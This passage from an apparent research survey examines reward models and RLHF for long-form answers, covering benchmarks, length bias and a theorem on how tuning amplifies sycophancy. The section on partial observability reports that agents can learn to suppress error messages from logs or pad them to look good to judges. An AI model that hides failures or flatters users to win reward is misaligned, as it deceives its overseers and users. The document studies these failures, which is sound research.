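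Reward models do worse when tested against human labels. For *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a team including ByteDance researchers collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Trained annotators scored each text for creativity, style and depth, and the team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. It also removed texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length. In the sample that the Tsinghua team reused, the texts average about 3,500 tokens.

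The four classifiers in this test chose the better text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 53.1% of the English pairs right. A later version of the same model picked the best of four answers on 73.8% of the writing items in Long-form RewardBench, which is harder than choosing between two. Creative taste may be unusually difficult to predict, but a difference this large suggests that the AI-labelled items contain cues that the human-labelled pairs lack.

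The classifier average is approximate because two of the four models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models, but only one model reached that, and only in English. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5%.

The Tsinghua team's own test, LongJudgeBench, uses expert labels for outputs that average about 9,250 tokens. Across 32 combinations of AI judge and instructions, agreement with the experts averaged 56%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference answer to compare against, reached 67%. Experts often disagree with each other about long text, so no judge could reach 100%.

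One item shows how a long answer can mislead an AI judge. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens on software commands and general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87.

| Test | Source of labels | Lengths of the texts compared | Best classifier | Best generative model | Guessing |
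|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | AI judges; correct answers in mathematics | Preferred answers 17% longer on average | 74.9% | 74.6% | 32% |
| Liu and colleagues, pairs only | AI judges, then a human filter | Within 10% | 68.1% | 91.9% | 50% |
| *Beyond Correctness*, English only | Trained annotators | Large differences removed | 62.6% | 81.8% | 50% |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* | Experts | Not matched | Not tested | 67.4% | About 50% |

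### Where reward models miss errors

An accuracy score doesn't show what a reward model misses, so Huang and colleagues also planted errors at known places in long answers. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 requests from the tasks other than mathematics, each at eight lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of an answer, and a similar but true or harmless statement at the same place in another copy. The rest of the text was identical, so a reward model could score the clean copy higher only by detecting the difference between the insertions.

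The number of insertions grew with the length of the answer, at one for every 1,000 tokens. This could mean that an 8,000-token answer contained eight errors, but the size of the test suggests one error per pair, with eight possible positions:

$$100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) \times 2 = 7{,}200$$

That is 100 requests, 36 combinations of length and position, and two types of error. It matches the number of pairs the paper reports.

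The researchers ran the test on one generative model, GPT-4o, and one classifier, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. GPT-4o did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally did worse on longer ones. It missed errors more often in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. Huang and colleagues link this to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make poor use of information halfway through a long input. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in financial documents, where models caught the most errors in the last third, fewer in the first and fewest in the middle.

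The classifier was much less affected by length, but it was much better at catching errors near the end of an answer than earlier ones. There are two possible explanations, both still guesses. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training on preference pairs. Both inputs in a pair start with the same request and differ only later, so the model may learn to give more weight to the later part. This explains why a classifier might give little weight to the request, but it doesn't explain as well why the beginning of the answer would also get little weight, since the two texts already differ there. The other possible explanation is the design of classifiers. According to *LongRM*, a classifier computes the reward from its internal representation of the final token. Errors shortly before that token may affect the representation more.

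The test used only one model of each kind, so it can't show that all classifiers or all generative models behave this way. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. If the pattern is common among classifiers, though, a policy tuned against one would be rewarded less for getting the opening pages of a report right than the closing ones. The test also covers only errors in a single place, while long reports often have more diffuse problems, such as repetition or the omission of an important topic.

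*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests newer AI judges on a wider range of faults. Researchers at Yale and IBM had a language model damage one passage in a research report, for instance by dropping evidence or drifting off topic. Two annotators checked that each damaged report contained the intended fault and no other major one. A judge then scored the original and damaged versions separately, and passed only if it gave the original the higher score.

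The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored the damaged report below the original in 47.5% of the 200 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35.0%. Ties count as failures, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing. Using such scores as a reward would do little to train a policy to avoid these faults.

Judges did better when they scored a report passage by passage than when they scored it as a whole. With the same criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 32.5% to 56.9% and GPT-5.4 from 38.0% to 55.3%. This suggests that they could detect many faults but gave them too little weight when scoring the whole report. However, some faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to detect when the judge saw the whole report.

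### Training on shorter and longer answers

Huang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of transfer. They made 30,000 new preference pairs in much the same way as the benchmark. They got the requests through instruction back-translation, in which a model reads an existing text and writes an instruction that the text would answer. They divided the pairs into four groups by length, trained classifiers and generative models on each group, and tested them all on Long-form RewardBench. If preferences over shorter answers didn't transfer, the models trained on the shortest group should have done clearly worse.

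The length of the training text made almost no difference to the accuracy of classifiers, but generative models tended to be more accurate after training on longer text. Their accuracy also depended heavily on the underlying language model, and versions built on Qwen were far more accurate than those built on Llama.

One possible reason for the difference is that a generative model has more to learn than a classifier, which only has to produce a number. The generative model has to read several long answers together, keep track of which is which, and write a verdict in the right format. Huang and colleagues found that existing generative models fine-tuned as judges often failed at the last step. When asked to choose among four long answers, one gave an unusable response 69% of the time.

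The classifier result is good evidence that a reward model doesn't need training answers as long as the ones it will judge. It is less clear how far this applies to the short answers in early RLHF data. If the researchers applied the benchmark's 200-token minimum to the training data too, even the shortest group had much longer answers than the Reddit summaries or Anthropic's conversations. Going from 500-token training answers to judging 3,000-token answers is a smaller jump than going from single sentences to answers of that length.

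The training pairs and the test also came from nearly the same process, so they probably share the same shortcuts. In the benchmark, preferred answers are longer on average and come mostly from large commercial models, while rejected ones come mostly from smaller models. A classifier could learn to recognise a stronger model's style in text of almost any length. It would then score well on this test even if it could not judge a long argument.

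Equal accuracy across the four groups can also mean that the classifiers didn't learn what long text requires from any of them. If 30,000 AI-labelled pairs contain little information about coherence or repetition, longer examples from the same source won't help much.

A stronger test would train reward models on short answers and evaluate them on long answers of equal length, with people labelling both. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable set of long examples, with more than 5,000 pairs of research reports and at least three experts judging each pair.

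Even a convincing result on that test would not show what happens when a policy is trained against the reward model. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores were a useful but incomplete guide to results after RLHF. A high-scoring reward model could still produce a much worse policy if the two came from different model families.

### Long inputs with short answers

*LongRM* introduces a similarly named benchmark, Long-RewardBench, which mainly varies the length of the input. Each question comes with about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of context, and the tasks include answering questions about documents, summarising them and citing them correctly. The main breakdown lists 1,900 items, though the paper also gives the total as 2,200.

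The labels come from automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary, and from answers that the team at Soochow University made worse on purpose. To do this, the team might remove the document containing the key information or add thousands of tokens of distracting text before the model answered. A test of long inputs is still relevant to long answers, because a reward model judging a ten-page report takes that report as input.

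Generative models performed very poorly on long contexts. In an early experiment with two-way choices, most of them did well with contexts under 1,000 tokens but scored below 50% at 4,000. Scores so far below chance usually mean that a model failed to give a usable answer. On the full benchmark, two models scored zero at every length of 16,000 tokens or more.

The researchers then trained reward models in two stages. For the first, they needed reliable judgements about very long contexts, which are hard to get even from strong models. They gave a strong model only the relevant passages, recorded its judgement, and then put the irrelevant passages back until the context reached the target length. The reward model learned to give the same judgement from the full context.

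The second stage used a variant of DPO to make the model's explanations agree with its verdicts. Several strong models scored each candidate answer separately. The researchers then used the explanation with the most agreement as the good example and those with the least as bad examples. At both stages, they mixed short examples into the training data so the model wouldn't forget how to judge ordinary conversations.

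| Model | Long-RewardBench before training | After the first stage | After both stages | RewardBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5% | 38.6% | 43.7% | 84.4%, 84.3% |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 36.1% | 37.8% | 82.1%, 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.0% | 35.7% | 40.5% | 70.6%, 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3% | 38.6% | 43.9% | 81.5%, 78.1% |

The gains are large, and they bring three of the four models close to or above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 40.9%. But random choice would score 37.5%, according to the paper, so all four models started below chance and the best finished only about six points above it. Part of the improvement must come from learning to give a valid answer at all. At 128,000 tokens, Con-J-Qwen2-7B went from 0.8% to 73.9% on two-way choices, and poor judgement alone can't explain a starting score so far below chance.

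Without special training, classifiers again did better than generative models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.1% before the researchers adapted it and 52.4% afterwards, and a second classifier went from 47.6% to 50.5%. Both started above the final score of every generative model in the table. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that classifiers depend less on the length of their training text.

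The Soochow team also used its reward models to choose training data. For each of 4,000 prompts with long contexts, a language model wrote two answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one with the higher score. When they used the long-context reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 34.97 to 35.90 on LongBench, a test of long-document tasks. When they used the original reward model, it fell to 34.56. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which started at 37.81 and scored 38.01 with the long-context reward model and 37.54 with the original.

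## Mathematical analyses of what optimisation amplifies

Tests of reward models show which answers score higher, but developers also need to know how tuning against those scores changes a policy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) answer part of this question exactly by deriving how much more often a policy agrees with a user's false belief after tuning. Their central theorem applies to any measurable trait of an answer, including length.

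### How tuning changes the mix of answers

The derivation starts from the formula behind DPO, which gives the policy that does best under the penalised reward. It is easier to read with $k$ in place of $1/\beta$, because a larger $k$ then means stronger optimisation pressure:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_k(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)}$$

The weight $e^{kr}$ makes some answers more common and others rarer, but tuning can't produce an answer that the starting model would never give.

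Let $g$ be any trait of an answer, such as its length, or whether it agrees with the user (1 for yes, 0 for no). After tuning, the average of $g$ is $E[g\,e^{kr}]/Z_k$, where $E$ is an average over the starting model's answers to the prompt and $Z_k = E[e^{kr}]$. Subtracting the starting average gives the change:

$$\frac{E[g\,e^{kr}] - E[g]\,E[e^{kr}]}{Z_k} = \frac{\text{Cov}(g,\, e^{kr})}{Z_k}$$

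The numerator is the covariance between the trait and the weight. The trait becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that answers with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't respond to the trait itself. If it gives higher scores to answers with worked examples, and those answers are longer, tuning will make answers longer.

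For a yes-or-no trait, the theorem reduces to a comparison of two groups. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, then agreement changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose a user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 30% of the starting model's answers agree. Every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, every correcting answer earns 0, and $k$ is 1. The average weight is then $e$, or 2.718, for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting answers. The change is 0.21 × 1.718 / 1.515, or 0.238, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. With $k$ at 2 it reaches 76%, and with $k$ at 3 it reaches 90%.

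The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. If 1% of its answers agreed with the user, the same reward and pressure would raise agreement to just 2.7%. Tuning can therefore change behaviour most on questions where the model was already inconsistent. Shapira and colleagues also use the two-group formula to derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent any increase.

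When the pressure is low, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, and the change in any trait is roughly $k$ times its covariance with the reward itself. Whether agreement rises or falls then depends only on the reward tilt, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. In the Sydney example, this approximation gives a rise of 21 points instead of 24. Shapira and colleagues measured a positive tilt on roughly 30% to 40% of their test prompts.

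Under stronger pressure, the average reward can give the wrong direction for the change in agreement, because the exponential gives far more weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose that agreeing answers still earn 1, but a tenth of the correcting answers explain the mistake so well that they earn 5, while the rest earn 0. Correcting answers now average 0.5, so the tilt is positive. Light pressure ($k$ at 0.2) raises agreement slightly, from 30% to 31%. With $k$ at 1, the corrections that earn 5 dominate and agreement falls to 7%. Agreement can also rise despite a negative tilt, if a few agreeing answers have very high rewards.

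### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N has its own form of the theorem. Let $U$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The answer wins if the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which happens with probability $U^{N-1}$. The change in any trait is then

$$N \cdot \text{Cov}(g,\, U^{N-1})$$

The proof assumes that no two answers have the same reward, which isn't true in the Sydney example, but the result is easy to calculate directly. The best of four answers agrees with the user unless all four correct the user, so the probability of agreement is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With 16 answers, it is 99.7%.

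Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards. If agreeing answers scored 0.01 higher than correcting ones instead of 1 higher, best-of-4 would still choose an agreeing answer 76% of the time, whereas reweighting with $k$ at 1 would produce one 30.2% of the time. Real rewards vary for many other reasons, so such a small gap would rarely decide which answer is chosen. But when answers are otherwise close, best-of-N can turn a very slight bias into a large change in behaviour.

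### How biased choices produce a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues next ask which human choices lead a reward model to favour agreement. The relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, take the probability $P$ that people choose the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average over the pairs that the starting model would produce:

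$$B = E\left[\log \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and data is unlimited, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds of the choice. The average, $B$, is then exactly the reward tilt.

A small preference can cause a large change. If people choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons for every mixed pair, the log-odds are log(55/45), or 0.2. Starting from 30% agreement, tuning raises agreement to 34% when $k$ is 1, and to 76% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and $k$ is therefore 10.

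Increasing the scale of the reward has the same effect as increasing optimisation pressure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. An accuracy score can't reveal this difference because it counts only correct rankings.

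A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive tilt. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers are plausible and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer then wins 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the plausible answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so the average is −0.09. The reward model would score corrections higher on average, because the absurd answers, though few, have such strongly negative log-odds.

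The link between $B$ and the tilt can also fail to hold if human choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C must equal those of A beating C. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which choices among four answers violate this rule. $B$ is 0.32, but the best-fitting reward has a tilt of −0.07.

They also prove that a large enough bias produces a positive tilt even when the model fits poorly. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model is off by one percentage point on average, the tilt is at least $B - 0.11$. The 55% preference, with a $B$ of 0.2, would then still produce a positive tilt. With an average error of two points, a positive tilt would no longer be guaranteed.

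Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches their own belief. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and policies become more sycophantic when prompt writers label the answers than when someone else does.

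They do not test the conjecture, but early RLHF data includes both arrangements. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between replies to their own messages, while OpenAI's labellers judged summaries of strangers' Reddit posts. A fair test would have the original writers and independent raters judge the same answers to the same prompts. Some prompts would need to express false beliefs, since a neutral question states no belief for the model to agree with.

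### Applying the theorem to length

If $g$ is the number of tokens in an answer, the theorem gives the change in average length. When optimisation pressure is low, this change is about $k$ times the covariance between length and reward.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write the reward as underlying quality plus a bias term that depends only on length. This splits the covariance between reward and length into two parts. The first is positive if better answers tend to be longer, and the second is positive if the reward model scores longer answers higher regardless of quality. The effect of tuning on length depends on the sum of the two, so longer answers after RLHF aren't enough to show that the reward model has a length bias. The theorem also doesn't show whether the added text is useful.

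The total covariance is often positive. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model. A correlation pooled across prompts is only a rough guide, since the theorem concerns different answers to the same prompt. The predicted effect can be large. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), average answer length on one benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens after tuning against a length-biased reward.

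Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a wordy correct answer (477 words). An older model chose the correct answer over the wrong one much more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy, which the paper links to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. If the covariance between length and reward is also negative in ordinary use, tuning against such a model would make answers shorter.

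### From short pairs to long text

A bias towards length that barely affects short answers could matter much more in long ones, because long answers can differ by thousands of tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 extra tokens add 0.2 to the log-odds that an answer is preferred. If two short answers are equally good but differ by 100 tokens, the longer one is then preferred 55% of the time. If the effect stays linear, 2,000 extra tokens add 4.0, and the longer of two equally good reports is preferred 98% of the time.

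At that rate, length could outweigh quality. An answer with a quality advantage worth 2.0 in log-odds would beat a rival of equal length 88% of the time, but would beat a rival 1,000 tokens longer only half the time.

The covariance theorem gives a second reason why long answers could be more vulnerable. If the reward rises by $a$ for each extra token, the covariance between length and reward includes $a$ times the variance of length. Leaving quality aside, low pressure therefore changes the average length by about

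$$k \cdot a \cdot \text{Var}(\text{length})$$

Suppose short answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and reports average 2,000 with a standard deviation of 500. If $a$ is 0.002, as in the illustration, and $k$ is 1, the same bias per token lengthens the average short answer by 5 tokens (2.5%) and the average report by 500 (25%).

These results all assume a linear relationship. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same formula would add 5,000 tokens to a 2,000-token report, which is a good reason to doubt that the relationship stays linear that far.

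Some evidence suggests that the reward levels off as answers get longer. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Anthropic's conversations and fitted a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. Since the answers in those data are mostly short, the curve provides little evidence about reports of several thousand tokens.

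In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) assumed a curve that levels off when they corrected an AI judge's choices for length. They used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of the difference in length, which is nearly straight for small differences and flat for large ones. They chose it because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns, so the curve's shape isn't separate evidence of diminishing returns.

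A further possibility is that people and reward models respond to the ratio of two lengths. An answer of 6,000 tokens would then have the same advantage over one of 4,000 as an answer of 300 has over one of 200. The shape of the curve makes a large difference to the illustration:

| How the reward depends on length | Win rate of a report with 2,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|
| Straight line, 0.2 per 100 tokens | 98% |
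| Tanh curve, nearly flat after about 1,000 extra tokens | 73% |
| Ratio of the two lengths (6,000 tokens against 4,000) | 55% |
| Straight line up to 100 tokens, then flat | 50% |

The size of the length difference barely affected the choices of the lawyers who compared legal drafts, so they fit the lower rows better than the first row. But a reward model trained on short pairs could still extrapolate differently from these human judges.

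### When judges see only part of what happened

Even judges with sensible preferences can produce a harmful reward if they can't see everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an AI agent that carries out a task while a person sees only part of its work, such as a log. The judge forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the option with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the judge had seen everything, so it learns to reward work that looks good to the judge.

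Let $G$ be the true value of what the agent did and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the judge's estimate. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

If the judge values a piece of work at 8 and its true value is 6, the overestimation error $E^+$ is 2. If the judge values it at 6 and its true value is 8, the underestimation error $E^-$ is 2.

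When the policy that looks best differs from the one that is truly best, the policy that looks best has a higher estimated value and a lower true value, so its average $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ must be higher. Since $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$, judges must overestimate its work more than they do the truly best policy's, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

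The paper's example of deceptive inflation is an agent that has to install graphics software. It can let error messages appear in the log or suppress them. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the judge has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A judge who rarely suspects hiding will rate such a log above one with a visible error, so RLHF teaches the agent to suppress errors.

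In the example of overjustification, an agent must install a Python package. By default, a successful installation produces no message, but the agent can turn on detailed logging. The judge would rather not read a long log but doubts that an installation with no message succeeded. If those doubts are strong enough, RLHF teaches the agent to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan next steps.

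### How well this fits a reader who skims

In a long answer, the whole text can be compared to what happened, and the passages someone reads to the log. If two reports differ only in passages that judges skip, the judges have no basis for preferring the more accurate one. A reward model trained on their choices receives the full text, but the labels give it no reason to penalise errors in those passages. This is a realistic concern because the lawyers had time to read only a few hundred words in a typical comparison.

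Overjustification could also cause verbosity. A reader who can't check a report may be reassured by a long account of the search, a careful list of caveats or dozens of citations. RLHF could then make reports longer even if every judge would prefer a short one they could trust. This extends the software example, and Lang and colleagues did not test it on written reports.

The comparison with skimming is imperfect. The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, but two people may skim different parts of a report, and the same person may skim differently on another day. Headings and layout also affect where people look, so a policy could learn to put its weakest material where few will read it. On the other hand, a skimmer can stop and read closely when something seems wrong, which the judge in the model can't do.

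The theorem also compares the tuned policy with the best possible one, not with the model before tuning. RLHF from judges who skim could therefore improve a model a great deal and still fall short of that best policy. The theorem doesn't give the size of the shortfall or predict which of the two failures will occur.

Knowing exactly what judges saw and believed would help only in some cases. A reward model that used this information could be used to infer the judge's true preferences in the Python example, but not in the graphics example, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF never produced the best policy, while the corrected method produced it in three, one of them by luck. To apply this method to reports, a developer would need to know which passages each judge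 had read and what they assumed about the rest.

### What the proofs assume

Unlimited data is the most important assumption for long text. The result about mixed pairs assumes that the reward model has learned people's choices between the kinds of answers the policy writes. If the policy writes reports, the reward model needs unlimited comparisons of reports. Preferences over short answers then wouldn't need to transfer, so the theorem can't establish whether they do. Extrapolating from short pairs requires a separate assumption about the shape of the reward.

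The covariance theorem makes no assumption about where the reward came from, but it assumes exact optimisation. PPO only approximates the ideal policy, and a developer may stop training well before reaching it. The best-of-N result avoids this problem because it describes the sampling procedure exactly.

Low-pressure approximations are also limited because covariances change as the policy changes. Shapira and colleagues show that, at any level of pressure, a small further increase changes a trait in proportion to its covariance with the reward among the answers the tuned policy now gives. A bias that was harmless in the starting model's answers may therefore become important as pressure increases, and an important one may fade.

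Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful bias correction from one that shifts optimisation pressure to another trait, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. In their experiment, a length penalty made answers shorter but also more overconfident and less often correct on open-ended factual questions. To detect such a shift, developers have to examine answers from the tuned policy and measure several traits at once.

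## Training experiments on response length

The covariance theorem predicts that tuning will lengthen answers when longer answers earn higher rewards. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' answers before and after training. In most of these experiments the answers grew longer, sometimes far longer than those in the preference data. In the most careful experiment, researchers traced the growth to the reward model. It is much harder to establish how much of the added text was padding.

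### Three settings with short answers

Singhal and colleagues started this line of research with an experiment that used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of preference pairs. In the WebGPT set, people chose the better answer. In the Stack set, taken from a technical question-and-answer site, the answer with more upvotes counted as better. In the RLCD set, a language model was prompted to write one helpful and one unhelpful answer, and the first was labeled as better.

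For each set, the team trained a reward model and tuned a policy against it with PPO. They also sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each group, which is the correlation that matters for the theorem.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before tuning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
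| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The team stopped answers at about 256 tokens, so the Stack answers had no room to grow further.

The last row of the table comes from a comparison within length bands. A policy can raise its average reward by writing better answers of the same length, or just by writing longer ones. To separate the two, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after tuning inside each band:

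$$\text{gain at equal length} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ before}})}{\sum_b n_b}$$

Here $b$ is a band, $n_b$ is the number of answers in it from both models, and $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in that band. If tuning only moved answers from low-scoring short bands to high-scoring long ones, this figure would be zero even though the overall reward rose.

On WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82, but the gain at equal length was only 0.02. The two figures were 0.94 and 0.25 on RLCD, and 0.89 and 0.48 on Stack. Stack kept the largest share of its gain at equal length, which may partly be because the limit on length left the policy less room to raise its reward with longer answers.

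The 2% figure for WebGPT is less reliable because few answers after tuning were as short as the old ones, which left little to compare in most length bands. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a drift penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens on average. The share of the gain that remained at equal length was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain in two of the three settings.

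### A reward for length alone

The team then removed the learned reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of that length received a reward of 1, and one half as long received 0.5, regardless of content. As a further baseline, the team sampled eight answers from the untuned model and kept the longest. AI judges imitating human annotators then compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the untuned model.

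| Setting | PPO with the reward model | PPO with the length reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so ordinary PPO gained eight percentage points on WebGPT and the length reward gained six. In the other two settings, the length reward reproduced all of ordinary PPO's gain.

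The results in the last column suggest that the judges did more than count words. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length won more often than the longest of eight samples, although its answers were shorter. Removing the drift penalty also made the length-trained policy worse on WebGPT and RLCD, even though its answers got longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to add descriptive content to reach the target length. If so, a reward for length may produce some useful detail as a side effect.

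The reward models were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, but tuning against them did hardly any better than tuning against a formula that does not depend on the content of the answer.

### Why the reward models favoured length

The preference data explain only part of the bias toward longer answers. Longer answers won 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. These majorities are modest, and reward correlated most strongly with length in WebGPT, where the majority was smallest.

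Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for several passes through the data and recorded how confidently each model ranked each pair of answers. Confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs, which means the models learned little from them. The confident rankings mostly favoured the longer answer, including when they were wrong. The WebGPT reward model agreed with people on only 61.5% of test pairs. Length seems to have been one of the few patterns it could learn easily, so a small imbalance in the labels had a large effect on the scores.

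Two comparisons make it unlikely that PPO itself, rather than the reward, caused the longer answers. The team trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a short refusal is often the best reply. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO against it did not lengthen answers. On Stack, after the team evened out the lengths in the preference data, the tuned answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before tuning.

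In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found weaker correlations between reward and length around the same time. They trained three reward models on Anthropic's conversations, starting from the language models BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca, and the correlations were 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 respectively. Answers lengthened in the reverse order, by 2% for the BLOOMZ policy, 7% for LLaMA and 34% for Alpaca, so the correlation alone did not predict how much they grew.

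The reversal is consistent with the theorem, because covariance depends on how widely lengths and rewards vary as well as on their correlation. The policies also differed, and the correlations may mix answers to different prompts. With three models, the reversal could be chance, but it is a good reason not to use a reward model's correlation with length to predict response length after training.

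Shen and colleagues also tuned a policy on Reddit summaries with and without the drift penalty. Without the penalty, the summaries were more than four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% to 42%.

### Tuning without a separate reward model

When Singhal and colleagues used DPO in their three settings, average length rose from 100 tokens to 164, from 203 to 248 and from 59 to 68. One might have expected DPO to only reproduce the small length difference in the data, since it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

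Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied the question in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Preferred answers in the data were slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in Anthropic's conversations and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost any answer in the preference pairs. A smaller $\beta$, which lets the model drift further from the original model, produced longer answers.

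Most of the growth in length came early in training. On Anthropic's data, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the preference pairs. The tuned model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, although further training made its answers longer and moved it further from the starting model.

Park and colleagues looked for the cause of the length bias in DPO's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. This reward had little or no relationship with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers the tuned policy wrote (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68). They conclude that the bias appears when the policy's answers differ from the texts it was trained on.

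However, part of that correlation may arise because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. In text that the tuned policy writes, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the policy tends to choose tokens that training made more probable. If each token adds 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 200 tokens scores 2. The reward would then rise with length even if the policy had learned nothing about length from DPO.

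The doubling of answer length doesn't depend on this analysis. It shows that a difference of a few tokens between short answers can lead a policy to write answers much longer than any in its training pairs. But the answers were still short compared with a report, so the experiment can't show how a similar model would behave when writing several thousand tokens.

### When AI judges measure the improvement

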